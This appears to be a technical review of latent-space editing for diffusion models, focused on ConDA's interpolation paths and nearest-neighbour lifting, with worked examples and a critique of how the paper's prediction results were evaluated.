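*Linear interpolation* takes a weighted average of the two end points $a$ and $b$, with a weight $\eta$ that runs from 0 to 1:

$$c(\eta) = (1-\eta)\,a + \eta\,b.$$

*Spherical interpolation* turns from $a$ to $b$ at a steady rate around the origin. If $\theta$ is the angle between them as seen from the origin, then

$$c(\eta) = \frac{\sin((1-\eta)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a + \frac{\sin(\eta\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b.$$

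On the circle, the spherical midpoint between 0 and 90 degrees is the example at 45 degrees, while the straight midpoint lies 0.71 from the centre. At 180 degrees the formula divides by zero, because the two arcs between the examples are equally long. The spherical midpoint also depends on where the origin is. If the whole circle moves three units to the right, the spherical midpoint between the same two examples lies 0.74 from the circle's centre, hardly better than the straight one. ConDA's contrastive loss uses only the distances between points, so it doesn't place the origin at the centre of the data.

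A *smoothing spline* uses the whole sequence of frames instead of two end points. It is a smooth curve $\gamma$ that Sandilya and colleagues fit to the coordinates $c_1,\dots,c_S$ of all $S$ frames by minimising

$$\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert\gamma(\alpha_s)-c_s\rVert^2 + \lambda\int\lVert\gamma''(\alpha)\rVert^2\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the position of frame $s$ in the sequence. The first term keeps the curve close to the frames and the second penalises bending. With $\lambda = 0$ the curve can pass through every frame, and with a very large $\lambda$ it flattens into a straight line. An edit moves along the curve from $\gamma(\alpha_s)$ to $\gamma(\alpha_s+\Delta\alpha)$, forwards or backwards.

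A *Taylor step* needs only the most recent frames. It continues the motion from its current velocity $\dot c$ and, at second order, its acceleration $\ddot c$:

$$c(s+\Delta s) \approx c(s) + \dot c(s)\,\Delta s + \tfrac12\,\ddot c(s)\,(\Delta s)^2.$$

The first-order version drops the last term. With frames one step apart, ConDA's generation algorithm estimates the velocity as $c_s - c_{s-1}$ and the acceleration as $c_s - 2c_{s-1} + c_{s-2}$.

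A *recurrent predictor* learns the motion from data. Sandilya and colleagues use an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state $m$. In outline,

$$m_j = F(m_{j-1}, c_j), \qquad \hat c_{s+1} = W m_s + b,$$

where $F$, $W$ and $b$ are learned and $j$ runs over the 20 frames up to and including frame $s$.

The last path connects two classes, such as patients who responded to brain stimulation and patients who did not. For each class $k$, a kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump on every member's coordinates and averages the bumps into a density $f_k$. The end points are the places where one class most outweighs the other:

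$$m_0 = \arg\max_u\,[f_0(u)-f_1(u)], \qquad m_1 = \arg\max_u\,[f_1(u)-f_0(u)],$$

and the path is the straight line $m_0 + \eta\,(m_1-m_0)$. As written, this formula does not contain the coordinates of the patient whose image the editor wants to change, so every non-responder would follow the same path. The paper's description of the experiment instead has the embeddings move along the vector between the peaks, which suggests $c_s + \eta\,(m_1 - m_0)$. The choice matters for a personal prediction, because only the second version starts from the patient's own point. Both are straight lines, so both can cross a region with no patients in it.

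### Taylor steps on a circle

Suppose three frames lie on the circle at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the task is to predict the frame at 90 degrees. The three frames have coordinates (1, 0), (0.866, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.866), and the correct prediction is (0, 1).

The last two frames give a velocity of (−0.366, 0.366). Adding it to the last frame gives the first-order prediction, (0.134, 1.232), which misses by 0.27. All three frames give an acceleration of (−0.232, −0.134). Adding half of it bends the path inwards, but not far enough, and the second-order prediction, (0.018, 1.165), still misses by 0.17.

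Much of the remaining error comes from the velocity estimate. The difference between the frames at 30 and 60 degrees approximates the direction of travel at 45 degrees rather than at 60. With the exact velocity and acceleration at 60 degrees, the second-order step would miss by only 0.02.

For longer forecasts, ConDA feeds each prediction back in as if it were a real frame. The first-order path then continues in a straight line. The second-order path bends at first, but its estimated acceleration halves at every step, so it soon straightens too. By the third prediction, which should land at 150 degrees, the first-order path is off by 1.49 and the second-order path by 1.20, both more than the circle's radius.

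### ConDA's comparison of paths

Sandilya and colleagues compared the operators on one sequence from each of three datasets: 3,000 frames of fluid flow, 6,200 frames of calcium imaging and 4,844 frames of one person's face. They applied each operator in the full latent space, and also in ConDA's coordinates and then lifted the results. Each cell of the table gives the average PSNR in decibels, first for the full space and then for the coordinates.

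| Path | Cylinder flow | Calcium imaging | DISFA faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.16 / 28.27 | 32.36 / 32.92 | 29.98 / 33.08 |
| Spherical | 28.11 / 28.27 | 32.68 / 32.82 | 31.13 / 33.13 |
| LSTM | 34.50 / 34.53 | 35.52 / 35.96 | 38.13 / 38.74 |
| First-order Taylor | 29.28 / 32.98 | 30.64 / 36.13 | 35.18 / 38.77 |
| Second-order Taylor | 35.29 / 35.70 | 38.00 / 38.58 | 38.27 / 38.99 |
| Spline | – / 35.70 | – / 38.58 | – / 38.99 |

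The spline has no score in the full space because of its software's ten-dimension limit.

Taken at face value, the table shows that for the best operators, the shape of the path mattered more than whether the path was in the full space or the coordinates. On the fluid images, replacing a straight line with a second-order Taylor step in the coordinates added 7.43 dB, while moving the second-order step from the full space to the coordinates added only 0.41 dB. The LSTM, which also follows curved motion, gained 0.03 dB on the fluid images and 0.61 dB on faces from working in the coordinates.

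The coordinates helped the first-order step most, by 3.70 dB on the fluid images, 5.49 dB on calcium imaging and 3.59 dB on faces. One likely reason is that an embedding of three or eight numbers can discard much of the jitter in the inverted latents. Each latent has its own small errors, and the first-order step magnifies them by computing $2c_s - c_{s-1}$. In the full space, this step did worse than a straight line on the calcium images. Lifting also helps, since it builds every predicted latent from stored ones, while a full-space prediction goes to the decoder unchanged. The comparison both changes the space and adds lifting, so it cannot separate the two effects.

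Linear and spherical interpolation in the coordinates scored within 0.1 dB of each other on every dataset. This fits the result for the circle shifted away from the origin, where rotating around the origin was little better than following a straight line.

The straight line's poor results also depended on the method used to invert the images. Replacing DDIM with Rex-RK4 raised the score for linear interpolation in the coordinates from 32.92 to 37.13 dB on calcium imaging and from 33.08 to 34.97 dB on faces, while the spline's scores moved by at most 0.13 dB. The spline's lead over the straight line on calcium imaging therefore fell from 5.66 to 1.47 dB. The paper also doesn't specify the distance between the straight lines' end points. A line across hundreds of frames is a much harder test than a Taylor step across one frame.

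### Why the errors are close to zero

Sandilya and colleagues also report the RMSE between predicted and true points on the trajectory. The spline's error in the coordinates is 0.00 on all three datasets, which they present as evidence that the coordinates make complex dynamics easy to predict.

The spline's formula suggests a simpler explanation. Its sum runs over every frame in the sequence, and the paper describes no held-out frames for this comparison, so the spline appears to pass through the same frames it regenerates. A flexible curve can always return to the points it was fitted to, so an error of zero would be expected. The image quality is consistent with this explanation, since the spline's PSNR scores are within 0.24 dB of those the model gets by inverting and decoding the same kinds of frames without editing them.

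A test of prediction has to hide frames before fitting the curve. The hidden frames have to be in consecutive blocks, because a single missing frame is easy to fill in from two nearly identical neighbours. In the held-out segments described earlier, ConDA's trajectory errors ranged from 5.50 to 11.02.

The second-order Taylor step raises a similar problem. Its trajectory error in the coordinates was 0.02 on the fluid images, compared with 3.16 for the first-order step. The printed formula cannot produce so large a drop. Let $d_s = c_s - 2c_{s-1} + c_{s-2}$ be the estimated acceleration at frame $s$. The first-order prediction for frame $s+1$ is $2c_s - c_{s-1}$, so it misses by exactly $d_{s+1}$. The second-order prediction adds $\tfrac12 d_s$, so it misses by

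$$d_{s+1} - \tfrac12\,d_s.$$

The length of this vector is at least $\lVert d_{s+1}\rVert - \tfrac12\lVert d_s\rVert$. Over a long sequence, $d_{s+1}$ and $d_s$ have nearly the same average length, because the two averages cover the same frames apart from one at each end. The second-order error should therefore be at least about half the first-order error for any long sequence. That means at least 1.58 on the fluid images, where the paper reports 0.02, and at least 7.1 in the full latent space, where it reports 0.26.

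Central differences would explain the figures. They estimate the velocity at frame $s$ as $\tfrac12(c_{s+1}-c_{s-1})$ and the acceleration as $c_{s+1}-2c_s+c_{s-1}$. With these in the Taylor formula, everything cancels except $c_{s+1}$:

$$c_s + \tfrac12(c_{s+1}-c_{s-1}) + \tfrac12(c_{s+1}-2c_s+c_{s-1}) = c_{s+1}.$$

The "prediction" would then be the target frame, copied into the formula through the derivatives. The paper's main text mentions only finite differences, so this is an inference, but it explains the near-zero errors in both spaces.

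If this is right, the last two rows of the table both measure reconstruction, so the 7.43 dB gain on the fluid images is weak evidence of how well a curved path fills in unseen states. The LSTM's 34.53 dB is better evidence that following the motion beats a straight line, because the LSTM works from 20 earlier frames. However, the paper doesn't say whether the LSTM was trained on the frames it was scored on.

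### Shortest paths under a learned metric

Splines and Taylor steps both need an ordered sequence. Two photographs of different people have no frames in between, so the path between them has to come from the model. One approach changes the definition of distance so that the shortest path stays near real examples.

Let $f$ be the function that turns a latent into an output, and $J$ its Jacobian. A small step $\delta$ changes the output by about $J\delta$, and the squared length of that change is

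$$\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\delta.$$

The matrix $G = J^{\top}J$ is the *pullback metric*. It measures a step in the latent by how much the output changes. The length of a path $\gamma$ is then

$$\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma_t^{\top}\,G(\gamma_t)\,\dot\gamma_t}\;dt,$$

and the shortest path is the one along which the output changes least in total.

The metric also determines how fast to move. Suppose a single coordinate $u$ controls the angle on the circle, but the angle in radians is $u^2$. The 180-degree example is then at $u = 1.77$, but at half that value, $u = 0.89$, the angle is only 45 degrees. A slider marked in equal steps of $u$ would hardly change the picture at first and then change it quickly. The metric here is $G = 4u^2$, and a path that moves at constant speed under it reaches 90 degrees halfway through.

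Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Score Manifold*, use paths of this kind to fill in the time between video frames. They apply the pullback idea to the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density, which a diffusion model learns as part of its training. The score points towards more probable images. Following a metric proposed by Saito and Matsubara in 2025, they set

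$$G(x) = J_x^{\top}J_x + \lambda_G I,$$

where $J_x$ is the Jacobian of the score at $x$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term gives every step some cost, so that no movement is free. They evaluate the score at a small amount of noise, since it behaves badly on perfectly clean data.

The circle illustrates why this keeps paths near the data. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 blurs the examples, and $\lambda_G = 1$. Along the circle the score is small and turns slowly, so half the circumference has a length of about 3.5 under the metric. On the straight route through the centre, the score grows from almost zero to about 86, flips direction at the centre, and shrinks again. The metric includes all of that change, so the straight route has a length of about 340, roughly a hundred times that of the curved route, even though its ordinary length is shorter.

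Finding the shortest path afresh for every pair of images would be slow, and might give inconsistent answers for similar pairs. Tauberschmidt and colleagues instead train a network $\varphi$, a method they take from Kapuśniak and colleagues, to correct the straight line:

$$\gamma_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 + t(1-t)\,\varphi(x_0,x_1,t).$$

The factor $t(1-t)$ is zero at both ends, so the path starts and finishes at the given images. To move the midpoint between 0 and 180 degrees from the centre to (0, 1), the network would have to output (0, 4), because $t(1-t)$ is one quarter there. Training minimises the path's energy, which is half the integral of its squared speed. An output of (0, −4) would take the path round the other way with the same energy, so the metric alone does not determine which route the path takes. For a given route, the energy is lowest when the speed is constant, so training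 also favours a constant speed.

Their approach also addresses the drift that took the repeated Taylor steps off the circle. They train a second network to output a velocity at every point. One part of the target velocity moves along the path, and the other, $-\lambda e$, pushes a point that has strayed by $e$ back towards it. If the network matched this target exactly, the distance from the path would shrink in proportion to $\exp(-\lambda t)$. If its error in the sideways part is at most $\varepsilon$, the distance eventually settles at no more than $\varepsilon/\lambda$, provided the point stays close enough to the path. The Taylor step has no such correction because it uses only the last few points, including any errors in them.

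A plausible path can still change features that the edit should leave alone. If turning the head slightly makes the route from a neutral face to a smiling one shorter, the shortest path will include the turn. To prevent that, the metric has to measure changes in particular features rather than in the whole picture. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (Balakrishnan, Gadde et al.) does this for GANs with two pullback matrices, $A_c$ for the features that should change, such as hairstyle, and $A_f$ for those that should stay fixed, such as a face-recognition network's 512-number description of the person's identity. At each point, the method looks for the small step $\delta$ that makes $\delta^{\top}A_c\,\delta$ as large as possible while keeping $\delta^{\top}A_f\,\delta$ close to zero.

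Continuing in that direction brings back the circle problem, because the points where the fixed feature keeps its value can form a curve. Suppose we want to hold the distance from the origin constant. A single straight step of length 1, at a right angle to the radius, raises it from 1 to 1.41. Ten steps of 0.1, each at a right angle to the current radius, raise it only to 1.05. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect the drift along a straight line to grow with the square of the length travelled, so they recompute the allowed directions at every step. In tests with 50 generated faces and six paths from each, recomputing reduced the change in identity without reducing the change in hairstyle or facial geometry.

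Both kinds of path got worse with distance. In living-room scenes, furniture meant to stay fixed often shifted slightly at each step, and visible flaws accumulated as the path entered improbable regions. Unlike the score metric, holding one feature constant does not keep a path near the data.

The calculation also takes a lot of compute. Each step where the directions change needs one more run of the generator than there are numbers in the latent, which is 513 runs for StyleGAN2. ConDA's latents have 4,096 numbers, so each such step would need 4,097 runs of the diffusion sampler, or about seven minutes even at Rex-RK4's speed of 0.10 seconds per fluid image.

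### Building the metric into the model

Isometric diffusion (Hahm et al., 2024) changes the model to avoid having to compute shortest paths. During training, it adds to the usual noise-prediction loss a penalty that pushes the model towards an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a common scale. Where this succeeds, the pullback metric is a constant multiple of the ordinary one, so simple interpolation already follows the shortest path.

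Sandilya and colleagues inverted the face sequence through a pretrained isometric model with Rex-RK4, then applied the same operators to the resulting latents with and without ConDA's coordinates. The scores are PSNR in decibels.

| Path | Isometric latents alone | With ConDA's coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35.14 | 35.11 |
| Spherical | 35.35 | 35.46 |
| LSTM | 38.75 | 38.30 |
| First-order Taylor | 38.70 | 38.31 |
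| Second-order Taylor | 42.51 | 42.51 |
| Spline | – | 42.51 |

ConDA's coordinates brought no clear gain here. The largest improvement was 0.11 dB, and the LSTM and the first-order step did slightly worse, whereas the first-order step had gained 3.59 dB on the same faces with Sandilya and colleagues' own diffusion model. They describe the result here as evidence that ConDA does not depend on a particular diffusion model. It also shows that the benefit of the coordinates varies with the model and may be small when the latents are already well organised.

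Linear interpolation also fell short in the latents trained with the isometric penalty, scoring 3.6 dB below the LSTM. The top scores are less informative, because three combinations of path and space all reached 42.51 dB with the same spread of 0.02, as we would expect if all three returned the original latents and the decoder rebuilt the original frames. That score is also 3.4 dB above the ceiling that ConDA's usual autoencoder sets for faces, so scores from the two models can't be compared directly.

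## Returning to the full latent space with nearest neighbours

ConDA has to lift each point on the chosen path to a full latent before the model can decode it, but the point's few coordinates do not determine that latent.

Many different latents can share the same coordinates. If a linear map turns 4,096 numbers into three, at least 4,093 independent directions in the full latent space leave all three coordinates unchanged, so a latent can move any distance along them and the decoded face can change completely. ConDA's encoder is nonlinear, but it loses information in the same way around each latent. Sandilya and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and call the embedding "lossy and many-to-one".

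Researchers who work on simplified models of fluids call this task the pre-image problem. Della Pia, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoencoders versus Numerical Analysis–Informed Manifold Learning for Navier–Stokes Flows* that it can fail in two ways. An edited point may match several latents, or it may match none because real examples cover only part of the coordinate space.

Lifting would be easier if no two real latents shared the same coordinates. A single simulation that never repeats a state could come close to this, but a collection of many faces is unlikely to, because ConDA's contrastive training pulls together latents with similar labels, even when they come from different people.

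### Averaging the nearest stored latents

ConDA's latent bank pairs coordinates $c_i$ with latents $z_i$. For an edited point $c$, the method finds the $k$ stored points with the closest coordinates, $N_k(c)$, and averages their latents:

$$\hat z(c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in N_k(c)}w_i\,z_i}{\sum_{i\in N_k(c)}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{d(c,c_i)+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two sets of coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A stored latent at half the distance gets about twice the weight.

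Sandilya and colleagues choose $k$ by cross-validation. They hold out some latents, use the rest to lift the held-out coordinates with each candidate $k$, and keep the value with the highest $R^2$. This score is 1 when the lift reproduces the held-out latents exactly and 0 when it does no better than their overall mean. The paper doesn't report the chosen values. Its experiments use a decoder from the CEBRA library, so anyone reproducing them would need to check that the library's weights match the formula.

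*Linear and Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction from Fluid Mechanics to Machine Learning* (2022) explains that such tests need held-out data because a point close to a stored one decodes to something close to the stored example, even if the encoding is poor. The problem is worse for video, because a held-out frame usually has almost identical neighbours in the bank.

$R^2$ also favours averaging. Suppose that latents with nearly the same coordinates have a common part, and that each adds its own independent detail with variance $\sigma^2$. A single neighbour then has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$ per number, because it lacks the target's detail and adds its own. An equal average of $k$ neighbours has an error of

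$$\sigma^2\Bigl(1+\frac1k\Bigr).$$

Averaging ten neighbours instead of using one reduces the error from $2\sigma^2$ to $1.1\sigma^2$, but the average keeps only a tenth of the variance of the detail. The value of $k$ with the best $R^2$ may therefore give a latent with little individual detail. Averaging independent noise also reduces the latent's norm, which can move it off-manifold.

### Requests beyond the stored examples

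Suppose the bank has four examples, with single coordinates 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the lift uses $k=2$. For simplicity, let each example's latent be one number, the strength of a smile, equal to its coordinate.

When the request is 3, the distance to the last stored point is zero, so that point gets an enormous weight and the lift returns latent 3. When the request is 4, the nearest stored points are 3 and 2, at distances 1 and 2. Their weights are 1 and ½, so the lift returns two thirds of latent 3 plus one third of latent 2. When the request is 10, the distances are 7 and 8, so the lift returns 0.53 of latent 3 plus 0.47 of latent 2.

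| Requested coordinate | Share of latent 3 | Share of latent 2 | Smile strength in the lifted latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2.53 |

Between stored points, the lift follows the request exactly. Past the last point it reverses. A request at a distance $x$ beyond 3 gives a smile of

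$$3-\frac{x}{2x+1},$$

which falls towards 2.5 as $x$ grows. From far away, both neighbours look almost equally distant, so the lift approaches their plain average. Pushing past the data therefore partly undoes the edit. Someone who drags a slider to 10 gets a weaker smile than someone who stops at 3.

If the lifted latent weakens the smile, the decoded image might not show it, because the sampler's target label could strengthen the smile. Decoding the same latent with the original label would separate the two effects.

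Lifting is also useful when repeated Taylor steps drift off the path of the data, because it replaces the stray point with an average of real latents. The result may look plausible but be the wrong state of the system, so a realistic image is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

Sandilya and colleagues added random displacements to the coordinates, lifted the displaced points and decoded them. As the displacement grew from 0 to 3, PSNR fell gradually, from 35.47 to 33.30 dB on the fluid images, from 38.10 to 36.96 dB on calcium imaging and from 38.24 to 35.51 dB on faces. They interpret the gradual decline as evidence that the space supports stable local edits. However, a lift that can return only averages of stored latents would limit the damage from almost any displacement. If PSNR was measured against the unedited frame, as the word "reconstruction" suggests, a lift that ignored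 the displacement would get the best score.

### Copies and jumps

If the requested coordinates match those of only one stored latent, the lift returns that latent. With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ and the next neighbour at a distance of 0.01, the matching latent gets more than 99.999 per cent of the weight. If two stored latents share the requested coordinates, the lift returns their average.

If the spline passes through the stored frames' coordinates, the lift returns their inverted latents. The spline's image scores in ConDA's comparison of paths probably depend on this.

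The lifted latent can also jump when the set of neighbours changes. Suppose $k=2$ and the stored coordinates are 0, 1 and 3, each equal to the strength of the smile in its latent. Just below a request of 1.5, the neighbours are 1 and 0, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the smile has a strength of 0.75. Just above 1.5, the neighbours are 1 and 3 with the same shares, so a tiny movement of the slider doubles the strength to 1.5.

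When a neighbour drops out of the set, the latent jumps by that neighbour's share times the difference between its latent and its replacement's. A larger $k$ makes that share smaller. Subtracting $1/d_{k+1}$ from each weight, where $d_{k+1}$ is the distance to the nearest stored point outside the set, removes the jump, because a neighbour's weight then reaches zero just as it drops out. ConDA's printed rule doesn't include this subtraction, so a smooth path through the coordinates could still produce a video that flickers.

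### What the neighbours can and cannot supply

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the lifted latent always lies in the neighbours' convex hull, the region that their weighted averages fill. Each number in the latent is therefore between the smallest and largest values that the neighbours have in that position.

This helps when the stored objects are physical states. *PDE-Free Mass-Constrained Learning of Complex Systems with Hidden States* (2025) includes a proof that nearest-neighbour lifting with such weights preserves the total mass and positivity of the stored states. For example, if all stored traffic patterns have the same number of cars and no negative densities, their weighted averages do too. This guarantee does not extend to ConDA, which averages noise latents and then passes the result through a nonlinear sampler and decoder. An average of two fluid latents may therefore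 decode to a flow that does not conserve mass.

Averaging can also mix subjects. Suppose Anna and Ben smile equally strongly, and their frames have the same coordinates. Lifting that point gives an equal average of their latents, which loses some of each person's detail. Such overlaps become more likely as contrastive training gets better at removing identity from the coordinates. If the encoder ignored identity completely, the coordinates would not determine whose face to return. A bank with all 82 fluid simulations could likewise mix latents from thin and thick cylinders.

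The tests on faces can't show how serious this is. Sandilya and colleagues ran their path experiments on one person, SN025, and did not report whether the bank also held other people's frames. If it held only SN025's, identity could not change. A direct test would put all 27 people in one bank, edit each person's expression, and measure how often a face-recognition network still matched the result to the original person.

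Mixing could affect the interpretation of the brain-stimulation images. The path from non-responders to responders takes five steps at a fixed coil angle of 90 degrees, and the stored latents nearest its end probably belong to other patients, mostly responders. Each patient's brain folds differently, and the folds affect the field. The paper presents the changes between the first and last images as cortical shifts that a responder-like pattern would require, but some could come from swapping one person's anatomy for another's. Only 30 of the 110 patients with outcome scores were responders, so the choice of neighbours is limited.

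Coverage matters even when there is only one subject. Della Pia and colleagues prove an upper limit on the lifting error for any weights that are non-negative and add up to one, which includes ConDA's:

$$\lVert \hat z(c)-z(c)\rVert\le C\,(q+h^2).$$

Here $z(c)$ is the true latent, $h$ is the distance to the farthest neighbour used, $q$ is the distance between the requested coordinates and the weighted average of the neighbours' coordinates, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how sharply the data curve around $c$. A denser bank reduces $h$ and therefore the error. Inverse-distance weighting does not minimise $q$. For example, with stored points at 0, 1 and 3, a request at 1.25 that uses the two nearest points gives an average coordinate of 0.83, so $q$ is 0.42.

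The proof assumes that each set of coordinates corresponds to exactly one latent in the data. Anna and Ben break this assumption. More frames of both would not help, because the lift would converge on a mixture.

Dense coverage also takes many more points as the number of coordinates grows. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs 1,000 points to fill a unit cube in three dimensions, and 100 million in the eight dimensions that ConDA uses for fluid images. A single video traces only a curve through that space. A few thousand frames can cover the curve well, but edits that leave it have far fewer useful neighbours. *RANDSMAPs* (Patsatzis, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also lists sparse data and the choice of $k$ as weaknesses of nearest-neighbour decoders.

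### Nearest neighbours against a small network

A neural network could learn the lift instead. Sandilya and colleagues trained one that takes the coordinates as input and has two layers of 256 units, followed by a linear layer with 4,096 outputs. They compared its PSNR, in decibels, with that of nearest-neighbour lifting, using the same ConDA coordinates for both.

| Images | Two-layer network | Nearest neighbours | Difference |
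|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder flow | 30.10 ± 1.62 | 33.90 ± 2.52 | 3.80 |
| Calcium imaging | 32.05 ± 1.02 | 35.01 ± 2.55 | 2.96 |
| DISFA faces | 34.08 ± 2.76 | 36.77 ± 2.58 | 2.69 |

Nearest neighbours beat the network on all three. The gaps mean that the network's squared pixel error was roughly 1.9 to 2.4 times as large. ConDA's scores vary between the paper's tables (calcium imaging is 35.69 dB in one and 35.01 dB in another), but by much less than its lead over the network.

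Part of the explanation lies in the training objective, which is squared error. Suppose the latents $z_A$ and $z_B$ have the same coordinates and occur equally often. The network can give only one answer, $m$, for both, and the loss

$$\tfrac12\lVert m-z_A\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert m-z_B\rVert^2$$

is smallest at $m=\tfrac12(z_A+z_B)$. In general, the best answer is the mean of all latents that share the coordinates, and a mean has less detail than its members. An experiment in *Diffusion Nets* (2015), an early use of a learned decoder for the pre-image problem, gives a visible example. Its network learned to decode small patches of a wavy image whose coordinates formed a circle. Points at the centre of the circle decoded to smooth patches, which is also what an average over all positions of the wave would look like.

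Nearest-neighbour lifting also averages, and with a large $k$ it estimates the same mean. Its advantage is that it can average only a few latents and give most of the weight to the closest one. If the closest latent comes from the next frame of the same video, its detail is nearly right.

The test favoured the nearest-neighbour method because the gaps were short. Sandilya and colleagues removed segments of 12 frames from the fluid video, 7 from the calcium recording and 11 from the face video. With stored frames on both sides, no missing frame is more than six frames from a stored one, which is 0.3 seconds for the faces. The paper also omits an obvious baseline, copying the nearest stored frame.

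The network was also small for the job, with about 1.1 million weights, whereas the latents of the one face video contain almost 20 million numbers. Its last layer combines only 256 values, so all its outputs lie in a flat subspace of at most 256 dimensions out of 4,096. That might be enough for smooth images, but noise latents vary in many more directions.

Other scores in the paper suggest that the network was a weak baseline. On the same kind of held-out test, PCA and the β-VAE, each with its own decoder, scored higher than the network on every dataset. However, those methods used different coordinates, and PCA chooses its coordinates to preserve as much of the latent as possible. The contrastive coordinates may have discarded information that no network could restore, or the network may have made poor use of what remained.

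An autoencoder's accuracy can depend heavily on its size. Della Pia and colleagues trained six autoencoders, all with five coordinates, on simulations of flow past a rotating cylinder. The average error on test data fell from 2.97 per cent with 1,803 parameters to 0.70 per cent with 275,735, then rose to 1.62 per cent with 4.3 million. They compared the best of the six with a nearest-neighbour method that found its coordinates with diffusion maps, a technique based on similarities between stored states. The two had comparable accuracy, and nearest neighbours did better in some flow regimes. Training that autoencoder took about 80 CPU-hours, roughly a thousand times the computation needed to find the diffusion-map coordinates.

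So nearest neighbours are a sensible choice for filling short gaps in a densely recorded video. ConDA's comparison doesn't show whether they also beat a well-tuned decoder when the edit goes beyond the data or when the bank contains many people.

### Other weights for the same latents

Local linear reconstruction keeps the neighbours and changes the weights. Della Pia and colleagues choose weights $b_j$ that rebuild the requested coordinates as closely as possible from those of the neighbours:

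$$\min_b\;\Bigl\lVert c-\sum_{j=1}^{k}b_j\,c_j\Bigr\rVert^2,\qquad b_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}b_j=1.$$

They then apply the same weights to the latents. When the request lies inside the neighbours' convex hull, $q$ is zero and the error bound shrinks with $h^2$, so halving the distance to the neighbours cuts it to a quarter. With inverse-distance weights, $q$ can be as large as $h$, and halving the distance may only halve the bound.

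In the example with stored points 0, 1, 2 and 3, a request of 4 or 10 returns latent 3, the closest the weights can get to either request. The edit stops at the edge of the data without reversing. Allowing negative weights would let it continue, so a request of 4 would return twice latent 3 minus latent 2. But if each latent has independent noise of variance 1, the noise in this combination has variance 5. At a request of 10, the weights are 8 and −7 and the variance is 113.

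Kernel methods use the whole bank at once. Kernel ridge regression, which the 2022 review calls the most common decoder for kernel PCA, sets

$$\hat z(c)=\sum_i a_i(c)\,z_i,\qquad a(c)=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(c).$$

The matrix $K$ contains the closeness of every pair of stored points, the vector $k(c)$ contains the closeness of the request $c$ to each stored point, and $\lambda$ limits how strongly the fit follows noise. The output varies smoothly with $c$. With a Gaussian measure of closeness, however, the output approaches zero far from the data because every entry of $k(c)$ does.

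*Learning the Latent dynamics of Fluid flows from High-Fidelity Numerical Simulations* (2024) decodes fluid flows with geometric harmonics, a closely related method. Geometric harmonics replace the inverse of $K$ with a version built from its largest eigenvalues, which leaves out the directions most likely to amplify noise. Combining diffusion-map coordinates with this lift is known as double diffusion maps. Patsatzis and colleagues prove that a network with fixed random cosine features and trained output weights approaches the same decoder as the number of features grows. They also prove that the decoder does not generally preserve mass, because its weights need not add up to one. The decoder is faster than local linear reconstruction because most of its calculation happens once in advance, while local linear reconstruction solves a small optimisation problem for every request.

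*Data-driven Control of Agent-based Models* (2022) uses both geometric harmonics and nearest neighbours as lifting methods. Some work on language models instead fits a spline from the coordinates to the model's activations.

The table gives the smile strength that four of these rules produce on the four-point example. The kernel row uses $e^{-d^2/2}$ as the closeness of two points at distance $d$, with $\lambda=0$.

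| Lifting rule | Request 2.5 | Request 4 | Request 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-distance weights, $k=2$ | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Local linear, non-negative weights | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Local linear, any weights | 2.50 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.64 | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Only the rule with unrestricted weights produces a stronger smile, and it does so by assuming that a straight-line trend continues. The more conservative rules keep the latent near real examples but leave part of the edit undone. All four rules compute their weights from coordinates alone, so Anna and Ben get the same weights when their coordinates match.

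### Storing the lost detail, or sampling it

One solution is to save the information that the coordinates leave out. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) does this for two-dimensional maps of large datasets, in which each dot represents one image. Ordinary methods for turning a point on the map back into an image always produce the same image for the same point, so their outputs form a surface that covers little of the full space.

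LCIP trains an encoder to give each example a second code of 16 numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the example from its map position and this code. A third network tries to predict the map position from the code. The encoder and decoder minimise

$$J = L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the third network's prediction error. Subtracting the second term pushes the code to leave out anything the map position already provides. On handwritten digits mapped with a method called UMAP, a separate network could predict the position from the code with an $R^2$ of 0.90 when training omitted the second term, but only 0.03 when training included it.

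For an empty spot on the map, LCIP interpolates between the short codes of existing examples, using either a weighted average of the 10 nearest neighbours or a smooth kernel method. The decoder then turns the interpolated code into a full latent. A user can also move the code towards a chosen target's code by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference.

Wang and colleagues tested LCIP on photographs of animal faces, using the 512-number latents of StyleGAN2. At one point on the map where cats overlapped with wild animals, the first output was a fox, and moving the code towards a cat's turned it into a cat. The user could therefore choose between the two animals, which a plain average would blur together. At one point on a map of clothing images, two older methods produced blends of high heels and boots, while LCIP produced a recognisable item.

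Much of the benefit comes from the stored code. When LCIP had to interpolate the code, its error on held-out examples was similar to that of the three competing methods. When it computed the code from the true example, its error was lower than theirs on the digits and clothing.

However, the code doesn't have labelled controls. In a study with 15 people, all transferred a smile from one dog to another, but they could not reliably transfer a dog's smile to a cat. Several had trouble understanding what the two sliders did. Wang and colleagues also say it is hard to know in general what the code controls, because that depends on what the map happened to lose. For ConDA, a comparable design would keep a code for the person's identity fixed while the coordinates changed the expression. Researchers would still need to check that the code held the identity and left out the smile.

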